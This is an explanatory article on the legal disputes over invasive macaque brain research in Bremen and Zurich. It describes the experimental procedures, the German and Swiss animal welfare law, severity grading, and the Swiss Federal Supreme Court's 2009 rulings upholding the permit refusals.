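# Macaque brain research before the courts: the permit disputes in Bremen and Zurich

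## What was done to the monkeys, and which laws decide whether it is allowed?

Neuroscientists in Zurich and Bremen have studied the brain by inserting electrodes into the heads of macaques, a group of monkeys that includes the rhesus monkey. Authorities in both cities refused permits for experiments on these animals, and the researchers went to court. The Zurich researchers lost when the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld two refusals on 7 October 2009. German courts overturned Bremen's 2008 refusal, and since a second refusal in 2023 they have let the experiments continue under provisional orders. The Bremen research will stop when the researcher, Andreas Kreiter, retires in spring 2030, according to Schirrmeister (2026) in *Ende der ungeliebten Affenforschung*.

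### The experiment, step by step

Kreiter has worked at the University of Bremen since 1997. His project, titled "Spatio-temporal dynamics of cognitive processes in the mammalian brain", deals with perception, attention, memory and the control of action, mainly in the visual system. The DRZE's *Basic research on primates in Bremen*, a chronology from a German reference centre for bioethics, also mentions hopes of progress in treating epilepsy and controlling prostheses. The city's administrative court, Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2010), gave the fullest description of the procedure in its judgment on the first refusal. The court noted that cognition researchers worldwide use the same basic design.

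New animals first get used to their surroundings and the staff, and then have surgery under anaesthesia. The team fixes a metal bolt, the head holder, to the top of the skull. The lawyer Carolin Raspé writes in *Zur Tierversuchsgenehmigung und deren gerichtlichen Überprüfbarkeit im Lichte des Art. 20a GG* (2016) that they cement it into the bone. In one eye they implant a search coil, a ring whose signal tracks the eye's movements. They also open the skull and set lidded recording cylinders into it, so that electrodes can later reach the brain without another operation each time.

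Training can take more than a year. The monkey sits in a primate chair, a Plexiglas box in front of a screen. The head holder locks its head in place because any head movement would distort the measurements. The monkey learns to keep its eyes on a point, then to solve harder tasks, such as releasing a button when a particular sign appears. It gets a small amount of fluid for each correct response.

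The method depends on that fluid. On working days, normally Monday to Friday, the animal drinks only what it earns. A session ends when the monkey's behaviour shows that it no longer wants to drink. On days off the staff give it more, but they reduce this ration for each animal until it is willing to work. Over a week, a monkey earns about half of its fluid and receives the other half on the days off. Raspé adds that the animals have free access to water between the experimental weeks.

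Whether this counts as deprivation was disputed from the start. In 2008 ZEBET, a federal office for alternatives to animal experiments, advised Bremen to drop the fluid control and reward animals that had drunk normally. Kreiter answered that no animal reliably performs long, difficult tasks for something it can get elsewhere with less effort. He said his monkeys were never dehydrated and learned, as they would in the wild, that they can meet a need only in certain places. The health authority saw the same routine as the repeated withdrawal of a vital resource from a highly sentient animal, and disagreed with Kreiter about what it is like for the monkey.

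Once the animal has mastered the task, the researchers lower fine electrodes through a cylinder into its brain and record while it performs the task. They can also leave electrodes in permanently and read them through a plug. When they have finished at one site, they implant new electrodes or further cylinders, so the animal may have more than one operation. This phase may last several years. At the end, they put the animal down and examine its brain tissue to verify the measurements.

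The Bremen project also includes variants in which the animals have the same operations but the team records under anaesthesia, at intervals of several days. In others, the team either keeps a monkey under continuous anaesthesia and kills it before it wakes, or injects a tracer that marks the connections between nerve cells and kills the animal a few days later. For these last two procedures, the researchers mostly use monkeys from another part of the project. The 2008 application was for 21 further macaques and 75 rats. By March 2026 the laboratory held 16 macaques, and Kreiter wanted ten more.

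The University of Bremen's *Freedom of Science* states that all the experiments comply with European and German law and that trained staff check the animals' health and welfare every day. In 2008, the university's own animal welfare officer called the housing and care exemplary. Both assessments come from a party to the dispute.

One of the two Zurich projects, described in the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's judgment *BGE 135 II 405* (2009), followed nearly the same pattern. Two researchers at the Institute of Neuroinformatics of the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich wanted to find out how the visual system improves with practice. They planned to use four rhesus monkeys. Each would have two operations, three to twelve months of training and a year of recording, in sessions usually lasting two and a half to three hours and never more than four. The monkey would see two vertical lines on a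 screen, the lower one shifted slightly sideways, and pull a lever to show whether the shift was to the left or right. A correct answer would earn a few drops of diluted fruit juice. On test days the monkey would not have free access to water, but staff would give it extra fluid some hours later if it had not earned enough. After one and a half to two years, the researchers would kill the animal to establish exactly where they had recorded.

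The Bundesgericht (2009) ruled on the other Zurich project in a separate judgment on the same day. The researchers wanted to compare the circuits of the neocortex, the part of the brain's surface that only mammals have, in 300 rats, 100 cats and 36 rhesus monkeys. They would have taken brain tissue from some animals during a three-hour operation, recorded from others under anaesthesia for 24 to 72 hours, and injected tracers into the rest, which would then have been woken up for one to fourteen days. All the animals would have died. None of the monkeys would have sat in a chair or worked for juice. The dispute concerned only the monkeys, and the permit for the rats and cats stood.

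### What an electrode shows that a scan does not

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, the usual method in humans, measures changes in blood oxygen from outside the brain. These changes lag behind nerve activity by seconds, and each point in the image combines the activity of a very large number of cells. Electrodes on the scalp are fast enough, but they blur together the signals of whole populations of cells. An electrode beside a nerve cell records that cell's own impulses to the millisecond, so a researcher can test whether the cell responds differently when the monkey attends to a shape and when it ignores the same shape. The Zurich researchers hoped to learn in which area of the visual cortex the improvement takes place and which changes in the cells cause it.

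Four specialists who evaluated Kreiter's work in 2007 found that non-invasive methods could not replace his for the questions he was pursuing. ZEBET disapproved of the fluid control but said the same about brain imaging in 2008. In the current dispute, the administrative court, Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2026), concluded that none of the alternatives it considered (non-invasive methods, cell cultures, computer models and research on humans) could produce the specific results Kreiter was after. By then the health authority no longer argued otherwise. The court also accepted his reasons for using macaques: their brains resemble the human brain more closely than those of other laboratory animals, they can learn demanding tasks, and the project builds on earlier findings that exist only for them.

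This result means only that no other method answers these particular questions. One can accept this and still doubt that the answers justify the harm to the monkeys, or think that a different method, applied to a different question, would do more for patients with epilepsy. The court treated such doubts as a separate matter, to be considered when weighing harm against benefit.

### Two constitutions and two statutes

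Germany and Switzerland each protect both research and animals in their constitutions and leave the details to an Animal Welfare Act. Differences between the two countries' provisions affected the outcome.

| | Germany (Bremen) | Switzerland (Zurich) |
|---|---|---|
| Research freedom | Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, with no written limit | Article 20 of the Constitution |
| Animals in the constitution | Article 20a, a state objective since 2002 | Article 80 (animal protection) and Article 120(2) (dignity of creatures) |
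| Statute | Animal Welfare Act, sections 7a and 8 | Animal Welfare Act of 1978; revised Act of 2005, in force since 2008 |
| The weighing | Expected pain, suffering or harm must be ethically justifiable in view of the purpose | Pain, suffering or harm must not be disproportionate to the expected knowledge |
| Who advises | Animal experiments commission | Animal experiments commission |
| Who decides | The city's health authority | The canton's veterinary office |
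| Who can challenge the decision | The applicant, against a refusal | The applicant; in Zurich also the commission or three of its members |

Article 5(3) of the German Basic Law protects research freedom, the right to do science without state interference. Many other basic rights come with a clause that lets parliament restrict them by statute. Article 5(3) has no such clause, so only another principle of constitutional rank can limit research. Until 2002 the Basic Law mentioned animal protection only in a list of subjects on which the federal parliament may legislate. That year parliament added animals to Article 20a, which requires the state to protect them but gives them no rights. Raspé argues that authorities and courts have since had to balance two constitutional principles, research freedom and animal protection, in every permit case.

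The Animal Welfare Act turns this into conditions. Under section 8, anyone who wants to experiment on vertebrates needs a permit, and the authority must grant it if the legal conditions are met, which lawyers call a bound decision. The authority cannot refuse because it or the city's parliament finds the research distasteful. Section 7a contains the conditions that matter most here. The experiment must be indispensable for one of the listed purposes, which include basic research, meaning research that seeks knowledge without a specific application in view. The authority has to start from the current state of science and check whether another method would achieve the purpose. Under section 7a(2) no. 3, the pain, suffering or harm the animals can expect must also be ethically justifiable in view of the purpose. Both Bremen refusals rested mainly on this last condition, which was in section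 7(3) at the time of the first refusal. How closely an authority may examine a researcher's argument that an experiment is ethically justifiable depends on the wording of section 8, which the federal parliament amended in 2021.

An ordinance also requires researchers to show, with scientific reasons, that no other species would serve the purpose before they use primates for basic research.

Swiss law starts from more constitutional provisions. Article 20 of the Constitution guarantees research freedom. Article 80 makes animal protection a federal task and mentions animal experiments. Article 120(2) tells the Confederation to respect the dignity of creatures, meaning their inherent worth as living beings. Sitter-Liver's *Zum Status der Kreaturen* explains that this provision dates from 1992 and covers animals, plants and other organisms. Its wording concerns only the handling of reproductive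 and genetic material, and the Zurich researchers did not propose to alter genes. The Bundesgericht applied it anyway, reasoning that the state can take account only of something that exists, so animals must have dignity outside genetic engineering as well.

Swiss courts also differ in what they may do with these articles, because Article 190 obliges the Bundesgericht to apply federal statutes as parliament made them. It could not have set aside the Animal Welfare Act for burdening science too heavily or protecting monkeys too weakly. It could only interpret the Act's open terms in light of the Constitution, and in doing so it treated research freedom and animal protection as equal in rank.

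The Act that it applied was the old one, of 1978. This limited painful experiments to the "indispensable measure" and left the government to spell out what that meant. Article 61(3) of the old Animal Protection Ordinance did so by listing four grounds on which an authority had to refuse a permit:

- methods without animals can achieve the aim;
- the experiment has no connection with life or health, promises no new knowledge about basic life processes, and serves neither the environment nor the reduction of suffering;
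- it tests a product about which enough is already known, or can be worked out from its ingredients;
- measured against the expected knowledge or result, it causes the animal disproportionate pain, suffering or harm.

Only the last of these, letter d, decided the Zurich cases.

The revised Act came into force while the appeals were pending. The Bundesgericht applied the old law, which had been in force when the lower court ruled. It saw no compelling reason to switch, since the revision had not made the rules on experiments stricter. The revised Act kept the test. According to the cantonal government's summary in a later case (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, 2015), Article 19(4) forbids an experiment that causes suffering or fear disproportionate to the expected knowledge. Article 20 allows pain only so far as the purpose makes it unavoidable, and more highly evolved animals only where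 lower species will not do. The revised Act also expressly aims to protect the dignity of the animal, which the old Act did not mention.

### Who applies, who advises, who decides

In Bremen the researcher applies to the health authority, which is headed by a senator, the city-state's equivalent of a minister. The university's animal welfare officer comments on the application. The animal experiments commission, an expert body under section 15 of the Act, then advises the authority, which decides. If the authority refuses, the researcher must first lodge an objection with it. After that he can sue in the administrative court, appeal to the higher administrative court and, within limits, go on to the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig. Because a lawsuit may outlast a permit by years, he can also ask for an interim order, a provisional ruling that applies until the court decides the main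 case.

In 2008 Bremen's commission split three to three on the application, and the chair's vote broke the tie in favour of a permit with conditions. The authority deliberately departed from this advice. In 2023 the commission again recommended a permit, and the authority again refused. It was free to do so because the commission only advises on the decision. Raspé thinks such commissions deserve little deference in any case. Most of their members are scientists with professional experience of animal experiments, which in her view creates an inequality of arms at the animals' expense.

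Zurich's procedure is similar, but its animal experiments commission has more influence. Researchers apply to the cantonal veterinary office, which passes the application to the commission. The commission makes a proposal and the office decides. The office may depart from the proposal only for good reasons, which it must give to the commission. The old Act required the commission to be independent of the office and to include representatives of animal protection organisations.

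The canton of Zurich went further. Its 1991 animal protection law allowed the commission, or any three of its members acting together, to appeal against a permit. The commission asked the veterinary office to reject both projects, but the office approved both, with conditions, on 16 October 2006. In Germany the matter would probably have ended there, and the experiments would have gone ahead. In Zurich the commission and several of its members appealed to the canton's health directorate, which revoked the permits for the monkeys in February 2007. The researchers then went to court, lost before the cantonal administrative court in March 2008, and took the case to the Bundesgericht.

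The commission was no longer a party in that last court, because federal law gives it no right of appeal there. The judges still considered its submissions because it performs an important public task. Sprecher writes in *Tierversuche* that this was the first time legal action had stopped contested animal experiments in Switzerland. In Bremen the authority refused a permit that the experts had supported, whereas in Zurich the office granted one against the experts' advice, and the experts could challenge the decision.

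### Proportionality

Swiss and German courts both use the proportionality test to weigh conflicting interests. A measure must have a legitimate aim and be suitable for achieving it. It must also be necessary, meaning that no milder means would work equally well, and the relation between end and means must be reasonable. *Güterabwägung bei Tierversuchen* (2011) describes suitability, necessity and a reasonable relation between end and means as established Swiss practice.

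In the Zurich project, four monkeys were to judge the position of lines so that researchers could learn how the visual system improves with practice. Both countries accept this sort of knowledge as a legitimate purpose. Suitability depends on the design. Recording from single cells while a monkey learns can show where the change happens, but a badly planned experiment would fail this test even if it hardly troubled the animal. The experiment is necessary only if no milder method, such as using a scanner or rats, would work. Two experts who supported the project stated that only humans and monkeys show this special form of learning, which rules out rats. The necessity test also covers details such as the number of animals, the length of the sessions and the kind of reward.

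If the experiment passes all of these tests, what it is likely to teach must still be weighed against the harm to the animal. This is proportionality in the narrow sense. The harm includes two operations, up to two years of use, a year of sessions with the head locked in place, restricted water and death. There is no common unit for comparing this harm with the knowledge gained. Specialists can help to describe each, but the comparison is a legal judgment, and most of the argument in both countries has been about who makes it and on what evidence.

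Swiss legal writers have two terms for the same division. An experiment is "instrumentally" indispensable if there is no other way to reach its goal, and "finally" indispensable if society cannot do without the goal itself. The Zurich researchers argued that basic research is always "finally" indispensable because knowledge is valuable in itself. If they were right, there would be nothing left to weigh once an experiment was scientifically necessary.

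The test can also apply to a refusal, which is itself a state measure that restricts the researcher's freedom. A refusal aims to spare the monkeys and plainly serves that aim, but a permit with strict conditions might be a milder means, and the loss to science must not outweigh the gain for the animals. German law combines both applications of the test in the requirement that an experiment be ethically justifiable. To decide this, the authority must conduct a harm-benefit analysis, weighing the animals' expected suffering against the importance of the experiment.

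### Grading the burden

In the European Union, Article 38 of Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes requires a harm-benefit analysis for every project. Annex VIII provides a way to describe the harm by sorting procedures into four severity grades. Member states had to write the directive into their own law, which Germany did only after its courts had ruled, in December 2012, on the appeal in the first Bremen dispute.

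| Grade | What the animal is likely to experience |
|---|---|
| Non-recovery | General anaesthesia throughout, from which it never wakes |
| Mild | Short-term mild pain, suffering or distress, with no significant effect on its well-being or general condition |
| Moderate | Short-term moderate or long-lasting mild pain, suffering or distress, or a moderate effect on its well-being or general condition |
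| Severe | Severe or long-lasting moderate pain, suffering or distress, or a severe effect on its well-being or general condition |

The directive does not bind Switzerland, which is not a member of the Union. In 2009 it was still a European Commission draft, which the Bundesgericht cited only for comparison. Swiss authorities use their own scale, from 0 (no burden) through 1 (slight) and 2 (moderate) to 3 (severe). Here too, a lesser burden moves up a grade if it lasts long enough. The University of Zurich's *Research Involving Primates* counts 190 primates in Swiss research in 2020 and classes most of the experiments as not stressful or only slightly stressful.

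German courts use fixed definitions of what experts are supposed to grade, and the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen restated them in 2026. Pain is an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage. Suffering is any other impairment of well-being that exceeds mere discomfort and lasts for more than a trivial time. Harm is a worsening of the animal's condition that does not soon pass. The directive adds fear, an unpleasant emotional state in expectation of something very bad. A monkey that is thirsty, bored and unable to turn its head may therefore be suffering in the legal sense without being in pain.

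To grade an experiment's severity, the authority has to predict the worst effect an individual animal is likely to suffer, assuming the researchers use every suitable technique to lessen it. Those techniques include removing any monkey that copes much worse than the others. The authority also has to consider how long the burdens last and how they accumulate. This is especially important for macaques, because several years of sessions in the chair, together with repeated surgery, are likely to be harder on the animal than any single session. The directive lists opening the skull under anaesthesia as an example of a moderate procedure. The court took moderate as the minimum grade for Kreiter's experiments, while the health authority's experts called them severe.

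In Germany, the ordinance on animal experiments requires research of outstanding importance if an experiment is graded severe and the considerable suffering it causes is also long-lasting. The health authority cited this rule as an additional ground when it rejected Kreiter's objection in 2025. If the suffering is not long-lasting, the grade is only a factor in weighing the harm to the animals against the benefit of the research. The Swiss Bundesgericht rated the burden on the four Zurich monkeys at grade 3, or possibly 2, and the benefit as fairly low. It held that even these ratings did not by themselves make the experiment disproportionate, because the grades are not quantities.

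## Why did the Swiss Federal Supreme Court uphold the Zurich refusals in 2009?

The Federal Supreme Court upheld both refusals because it judged that the knowledge expected from the experiments was too limited to justify the burden on animals so close to humans. Its ratings of benefit and burden came largely from the Zurich health directorate, and the judges saw no reason to change them.

The applications came from the groups of Kevan Martin and Daniel Kiper at the Institute of Neuroinformatics, though the courts left out the researchers' names. In the learning project, "Learning in visual cortex", four awake monkeys would have judged lines on a screen. The neocortex project, "Circuits of neocortex", would have compared the brains of rats, cats and 36 monkeys.

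The Bundesgericht's *2C_421/2008* (2009) concerns the learning project, and the official collection prints it in shortened form as BGE 135 II 405. *2C_422/2008* (2009) concerns the neocortex project and corresponds to BGE 135 II 384. Some references in Sprecher's commentary give these docket numbers with the year 2009, but the official text has 2008, the year the researchers appealed.

### From a renewal to the highest court

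In early 2006 the researchers applied to continue two existing projects with the same methods. Swiss permits last three years at most, and Sprecher reports that Zurich had always approved or renewed the institute's monkey experiments before.

However, the ethical advice had changed. In 2006 two federal advisory commissions, one for animal experiments and one for the ethics of biotechnology, published a joint report on primate research. According to a parliamentary question (Kantonsrat Zürich, 2007), its recommendations led to three outside opinions on the Zurich projects. The cantonal administrative court later went through each opinion on the learning project (Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich, *VB.2007.00156*, 2008).

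A neuroscientist and a neurologist supported that project. They thought that it required primates, that the method suited the aim, that clinical uses were possible and that the burden on the animals was justifiable. The third expert, a veterinarian and philosopher, called the aims rash or naive because he thought the study of nerve cells could never explain thinking or consciousness. He preferred studies with stroke patients and considered burdens of this kind too high for any purpose. The court found gaps in all three opinions. The two supporters had only briefly discussed what the monkeys would experience. The third expert had relied on a letter from another authority about a different, supposedly comparable experiment.

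On 19 September 2006 the animal experiments commission voted by five to four, with two abstentions, to recommend refusing the learning project. According to *Affenversuche bleiben verboten* (2009), a report in the Zurich daily NZZ, the commission based its argument on animal dignity for the first time. The veterinary office approved both projects anyway. According to a parliamentary question (Kantonsrat Zürich, 2007), one of the office's reasons was legal certainty, since authorities had already reviewed the projects several times and animal protection law had not changed. The politicians who submitted the question complained that the commission had appealed on the last possible day and had doubted research that the Swiss National Science Foundation considered scientifically excellent.

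On appeal the health directorate, the cantonal ministry to which the veterinary office belongs, revoked the permits for the monkeys. It accepted that both projects were basic research, but held that the less likely their results were to serve life or health later, perhaps in combination with other findings, the less suffering they could justify. The researchers hoped that the learning project would eventually help with stroke rehabilitation, but the directorate thought this very uncertain, and it set the project's burden at grade 3. For the neocortex project it agreed with the veterinary office on grade 2, but added that the project would use up 36 monkeys. In both cases it held that the special position of primates tipped the balance in the animals' favour.

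When the researchers took the learning project to the administrative court, the veterinary office sided with them and asked the court to restore the permit it had issued. The court dismissed the complaint on 27 March 2008. It ruled on the neocortex project the same day, in the Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich's *VB.2007.00157* (2008). Bolliger, a member of the commission, told the press that the dignity of animals had played an important part and that authorities might now reconsider some experiments. NZZ's *Umstrittene Primatenversuche in Zürich bleiben verboten* (2008) reported that he did not think the rulings endangered Zurich as a place for research.

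The researchers appealed to the Bundesgericht on 4 June 2008. The Federal Veterinary Office, the national authority for animal protection, asked the court to find in their favour. Two veterinary authorities therefore supported the experiments, while the health directorate and a bare majority of the commission opposed them. The researchers argued that the cantonal office had visited countless experiments and knew the burden on the animals better than the commission did. The judges refused to consider this new factual claim because the researchers could have made it in the lower court.

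### Why basic research gets no exemption

The researchers' main legal argument was that the courts were not entitled to consider how their results might be used. The Animal Welfare Act of 1978 defined an animal experiment as, among other things, a measure to test a scientific assumption or obtain information, and it required no further purpose. The researchers said Parliament had deliberately avoided ranking types of research, so the administrative court was wrong to hold basic research to a stricter standard than applied research. Their claim that basic research is always "finally" indispensable would have ruled out any question about its later usefulness.

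The Federal Supreme Court held that authorities must also weigh the expected knowledge, because the ordinance on the old Act required them to measure the animals' suffering against it. Neither the Act nor the ordinance had settled the balance in advance, because each case needs specialist judgment. The authorities therefore have to weigh the research interest against the animals' interest in each case, and neither automatically comes first. If new knowledge were always enough to justify an experiment, research freedom would always outrank animal protection, and the court held that this would violate the Constitution.

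*Güterabwägung bei Tierversuchen* describes the general idea behind such weighing as practical concordance, which means that conflicting constitutional values should each have as much effect as possible, without one simply displacing the other.

The court added that the researchers' view would make a permit requirement pointless, since the state requires permits to find out beforehand whether an activity harms other interests. This argument is weaker, because even if the value of the knowledge were beyond question, a permit authority could still check for alternatives, unnecessary animals and avoidable pain. But the wording of the ordinance is enough to support the conclusion, since an authority cannot weigh suffering against expected knowledge if all knowledge counts the same.

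The judges also rejected a strict division between basic and applied research. They noted that some basic research is pure, while some already aims to prepare for particular applications. The researchers' own papers placed their work in the second group. Both applications named two goals, knowledge about the brain and later clinical use, and the research programme behind the learning project aimed at clinical application. The court concluded that the authorities could count the clinical goal as part of the benefit, and that doing so was also to the researchers' advantage.

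### What the knowledge was worth

To assess the value of the expected knowledge, the Federal Supreme Court derived a ranking from the ordinance's list of permissible purposes, placing the protection of human life and health above learning about basic life processes. Its ranking puts experiments that promise a lot for human health first, those that promise a little second, and those that promise "only" basic knowledge with no connection to health last.

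The court accepted the two supporting experts' view that the learning project's expected findings would be considerable or of some importance. It also accepted that the clinical benefit was extremely uncertain, as the commission, the veterinary office, both cantonal appeal bodies and the researchers' own statements had indicated. Overall, it rated the benefit as relatively low.

The administrative court had looked more closely at the clinical claim, and its findings help to explain why no later court found the claim very convincing. On the application form, the researchers had ticked a box stating that the project had no association with human or animal diseases. The head of the institute had at first opposed the choice of a stroke specialist as an expert, arguing that such a person could at best comment on long-term potential. A closer link to a rehabilitation project with patients appeared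 only in a late brief, without evidence. Letters of support from other neuroscientists did not help either, because they praised the field or the larger programme and contained little about this experiment.

But the Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich had also warned that, although an authority may give a project extra credit for a likely medical use, it may not mark down the value of the results for basic research because their use is uncertain, since the use of any research is uncertain at first. The Bundesgericht was less careful when it wrote that the benefit as a whole was relatively low *because of* the extremely uncertain clinical usability. Strictly, an uncertain clinical benefit cannot reduce the value of the basic knowledge. The sentence is defensible if it means that the project kept the lower rank given to basic knowledge because a remote hope of medical use could not raise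 it. On that reading, though, even "considerable" basic knowledge about how the brain learns inherently has a low weight, which is what alarmed neuroscientists.

In the neocortex case, the researchers hoped that comparing the three species would lead to a unified theory of the neocortex. The experts considered such a theory fundamentally important but thought it would take several further steps, and the researchers themselves had written that nobody could solve the problem in three years. The Bundesgericht therefore considered it completely open when even the basic knowledge would arrive, with clinical use further off still, and rated the benefit as low.

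The researchers replied that the three-year limit on permits serves only to check periodically whether a project is still on course. They said the authority should consider whether the work would probably lead to the theory in the longer run. The court disagreed. It reasoned that reaching the theory would take countless more animal experiments, so crediting a single experiment with it would distort the result by comparing the knowledge from many experiments with the suffering in one. The authority may count only what the researchers can hope to learn from the experiment the permit would cover. The judges applied the same rule to the learning project and refused to consider the national research programme as a whole. The University of Zurich's *What do the Courts say?* summarises the rule as a requirement that the scope of assessment be the same for knowledge and suffering.

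The rule is even-handed, but it is hard on basic research. If a theory of the cortex ever emerges, it will come from a long series of experiments, each of which contributes little by itself. Weighing the benefit of the whole series against all the suffering in it would also be even-handed, but Swiss law doesn't allow for this because the authority decides on one application at a time. This puts projects at a disadvantage if their value lies mostly in what they add to later ones.

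### How the burden came to be high

The most contested fact about the learning project was its severity grade. Everyone agreed that the monkeys would largely recover after each operation, so the Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich looked mainly at the recording phase, when the monkeys' fluid was restricted and they worked in a chair with their heads locked in place. The court did not count captivity, which the law regulates separately, or the painless killing at the end, because the old Act protected animals' welfare but in principle not their lives.

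All the specialist authorities put the fluid restriction alone at grade 2 or higher. They disagreed about whether hours in the chair, over as much as a year, raised the overall grade to 3. Six members of the commission thought so and five did not. The veterinary office stayed at grade 2 because neither the records of earlier experiments nor its unannounced inspections had revealed disturbed animals. The German Primate Centre, in an opinion for the researchers, also assigned grade 2 and wrote that monkeys are usually relaxed during such recordings.

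The official guidance did not settle which grade applied. It gave an operation on a broken leg as an example of grade 2, and a fatal infection or cancer without early euthanasia as an example of grade 3. The administrative court thought the monkeys' situation was less severe than the grade 3 example, but probably different in kind from the grade 2 example. It also found that the health directorate had wrongly relied on examples of thirst in rats and mice on dry food, without allowing for the differences between rodents and monkeys. The court agreed with the researchers' side that a monkey's intelligence may make it feel a burden more deeply than a rat would, but may also help it learn to cope better. Because the evidence was divided, the court held that the directorate had stayed within its latitude when it chose grade 3.

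The Bundesgericht accepted the facts as the lower court had found them, as the law requires unless they are obviously wrong or rest on a legal error. It adopted the lower court's grades for both projects, calling the burden high in the learning project and relatively high in the neocortex project.

On one legal point, the judges broadened what counted as harm to the animals. The ordinance mentioned only pain, suffering and harm, whereas the Act also covered severe fear and considerable impairment of an animal's general condition. Like the administrative court before it, the Federal Supreme Court read the ordinance as covering these too, because the government may not use an ordinance to narrow a law passed by parliament. This was particularly important for the learning project, because the case for classifying it as grade 3 rested on the monkeys' general condition in the chair.

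| | Learning project | Neocortex project |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 4, awake during recording, each in use for one and a half to two years | 36, under anaesthesia, some of them awake again for up to 14 days |
| Basic knowledge | Considerable | Fundamental if achieved, but nobody could tell when |
| Clinical use | Extremely uncertain | Even more remote |
| Weight of the benefit | Relatively low | Low |
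| Burden | High (grade 3, possibly 2) | Relatively high (grade 2) |
| What tipped the balance | Closeness to humans, dignity of creatures | The same, and the large number of monkeys |

### What closeness to humans added

The "very strong" genetic and sensory closeness of monkeys to humans was decisive in both judgments. The Federal Supreme Court held that the closer an animal is to humans, the more weight its burden has and the more likely the experiment is to be disproportionate. A low benefit and a high burden did not settle either case, because the ratings are not quantities.

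The judges found support for this in several laws that rank living things. The old Act protected vertebrates in general, but invertebrates only if the government decided to include them. It allowed experiments on higher animals only where lower ones would not serve the purpose. The law on genetic engineering distinguishes between animals and plants. The court also considered the dignity of creatures, which it did not equate with human dignity but thought came especially close to it in primates. It found no additional argument on the researchers' side to weigh against these two points.

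Sprecher considers the macaques' closeness to humans to have been very important, perhaps decisive, and the structure of both judgments supports her view. The judgments are also easiest to attack on this point. The provision on higher and lower animals is a rule about choosing a species. The administrative court had found that the learning project satisfied it, since work on the visual cortex of lower animals would not yield results relevant to humans. The Bundesgericht used the ranking behind that rule again when it balanced the interests, which the Act neither forbids nor plainly requires.

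The health directorate may also have counted the similarity between monkeys and humans twice. It relied on this similarity when it assessed the animals' stress, and that assessment contributed to grade 3. It then gave the monkeys' interests more weight because of the same similarity. If similarity matters because it makes suffering more likely or more intense, the grade should already reflect it. It should be weighed again only if it matters for some other reason. The dignity of creatures could be such a reason, but the court wrote only a few sentences about what that dignity requires.

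The researchers could not easily deny the similarity, because they needed it to explain why results from macaques would apply to people. Tier im Recht's *Primatenversuche* (2017), a leaflet from a Swiss animal-law foundation, likewise observes that the features which make monkeys attractive to science also form a high legal barrier to hurting them.

### How much the judges decided for themselves

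Three bodies reviewed the veterinary office's permits, each with less power than the one before. The health directorate had to examine everything, including matters of discretion. The administrative court could correct legal errors. It said it would not repeat the statutory weighing as if it were the first to decide, but it freely reviewed whether the refusal was a proportionate restriction of research freedom. The Federal Supreme Court restrained itself further. It held that when the legislature uses an open term such as "disproportionate" to leave room for judgment, a court must respect that room, and that it should also be cautious where the lower body has special expertise.

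The Bundesgericht showed this caution most towards the animal experiments commission. It compared the commission to the federal commission for nature and heritage protection, whose opinions authorities may depart from only for sound reasons. Parliament had wanted the animal experiments commission to judge applications with broad scientific expertise, while the permit office handled the administration and wrote up the decision. The court therefore gave the commission's assessment considerable weight. The commission had recommended refusing the learning project by a one-vote majority, but the Bundesgericht agreed with the administrative court that this made no difference. The veterinary office also had expertise, but the administrative court considered the commission better qualified on ethical questions.

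The Bundesgericht decided the questions of law itself, and its answers apply beyond Zurich. It held that research freedom and animal protection have equal rank. The weighing of harm against benefit applies to basic research, and a later clinical use may count as part of the benefit. Only the knowledge from the experiment at issue counts. The animals' fear and general condition belong on the harm side, and their closeness to humans and the dignity of creatures add weight to that harm.

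The Federal Supreme Court did not disturb the severity grades or the cantonal bodies' doubts about clinical use. It also did not decide whether the administrative court had been entitled to rely on the ethical guidelines of the Swiss scientific academies, which the researchers regarded as mere recommendations. It no longer needed to, because it had found a basis in the ordinance itself.

It is less clear whether the court did the final weighing itself or only checked that the decision stayed within legal limits. It examined whether the administrative court had violated federal law, which suggests a limited review. Yet it concluded in its own words that each experiment would cause the animals disproportionate suffering, and that the lower court had been right to put their interest first. If this was the judges' own finding, a permit would have been unlawful, because the ordinance forbade disproportionate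 experiments. If they only meant that the directorate's view was tenable, they might also have upheld a permit had the directorate granted one. The passages on restraint support the second reading, and the closing sentences support the first. The court did not have to settle the question, because the refusals were lawful on either reading.

### A ban on basic research?

The universities were disappointed, and animal protection groups were delighted. Sprecher writes that some of these groups now hoped for an early end to all primate experiments. The researchers conceded that the court had not prohibited basic research on primates in principle, but they feared that the ruling might amount to a ban in practice. If authorities approved such experiments only where a practical benefit was visible from the start, hardly any basic research could qualify, because scientists can rarely foresee how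 their findings will be used. Switzerland would then be on its own internationally and at a serious competitive disadvantage.

Hansjörg Scherberger, a specialist in neural prostheses at the Zurich institute, moved to Göttingen because he feared he would get no more permits. Sprecher calls this a direct consequence of the two judgments. However, one of the press articles she cites appeared on 19 September 2009, almost three weeks before the Bundesgericht ruled, so the earlier refusals may already have persuaded him. Eric Rouiller, who worked with monkeys on spinal cord injuries at the University of Fribourg, spoke of a Pyrrhic victory for animal protection and expected the experiments to move to countries with lower standards. Göttingen hardly fits that description, since German law also requires a permit and an ethical weighing, but this one example does not refute his general point.

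The judgments themselves contradict the charge of a ban. The Bundesgericht wrote that by prohibiting this experiment it was not establishing an absolute ban on primate experiments at grade 2 or 3. Each decision depends on the weight of the interests in that case. The official extract, BGE 135 II 405, ends just before this passage.

The researchers accused the courts of introducing a ban that a committee of the National Council had rejected by 12 votes to 8. Maya Graf, a member of the council, had proposed prohibiting experiments at grade 2 or 3 on other primates and all but burden-free experiments on great apes. The judges pointed out that a committee is not the legislature and that this one had opposed only a general ban. The committee wanted authorities to keep deciding case by case and accepted that they could forbid individual primate experiments, citing the Zurich dispute as one example.

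The researchers' fear goes too far in one respect, because the court's judgment did not make practical benefit a condition. The court still treated knowledge about basic life processes as a legitimate purpose with its own weight, and a medical use as an additional advantage.

The rulings formally bind only the two cases, since the court did no more than dismiss two appeals, but the court's reasoning applies more widely. Every experiment on macaques involves animals close to humans, and almost all basic research has an uncertain clinical use. The neocortex project failed at grade 2, even though its monkeys would have been unconscious during the recordings. Basic research that involves recording from awake macaques will seldom fall below that grade, so most of the factors that decided these cases will count against it from the start.

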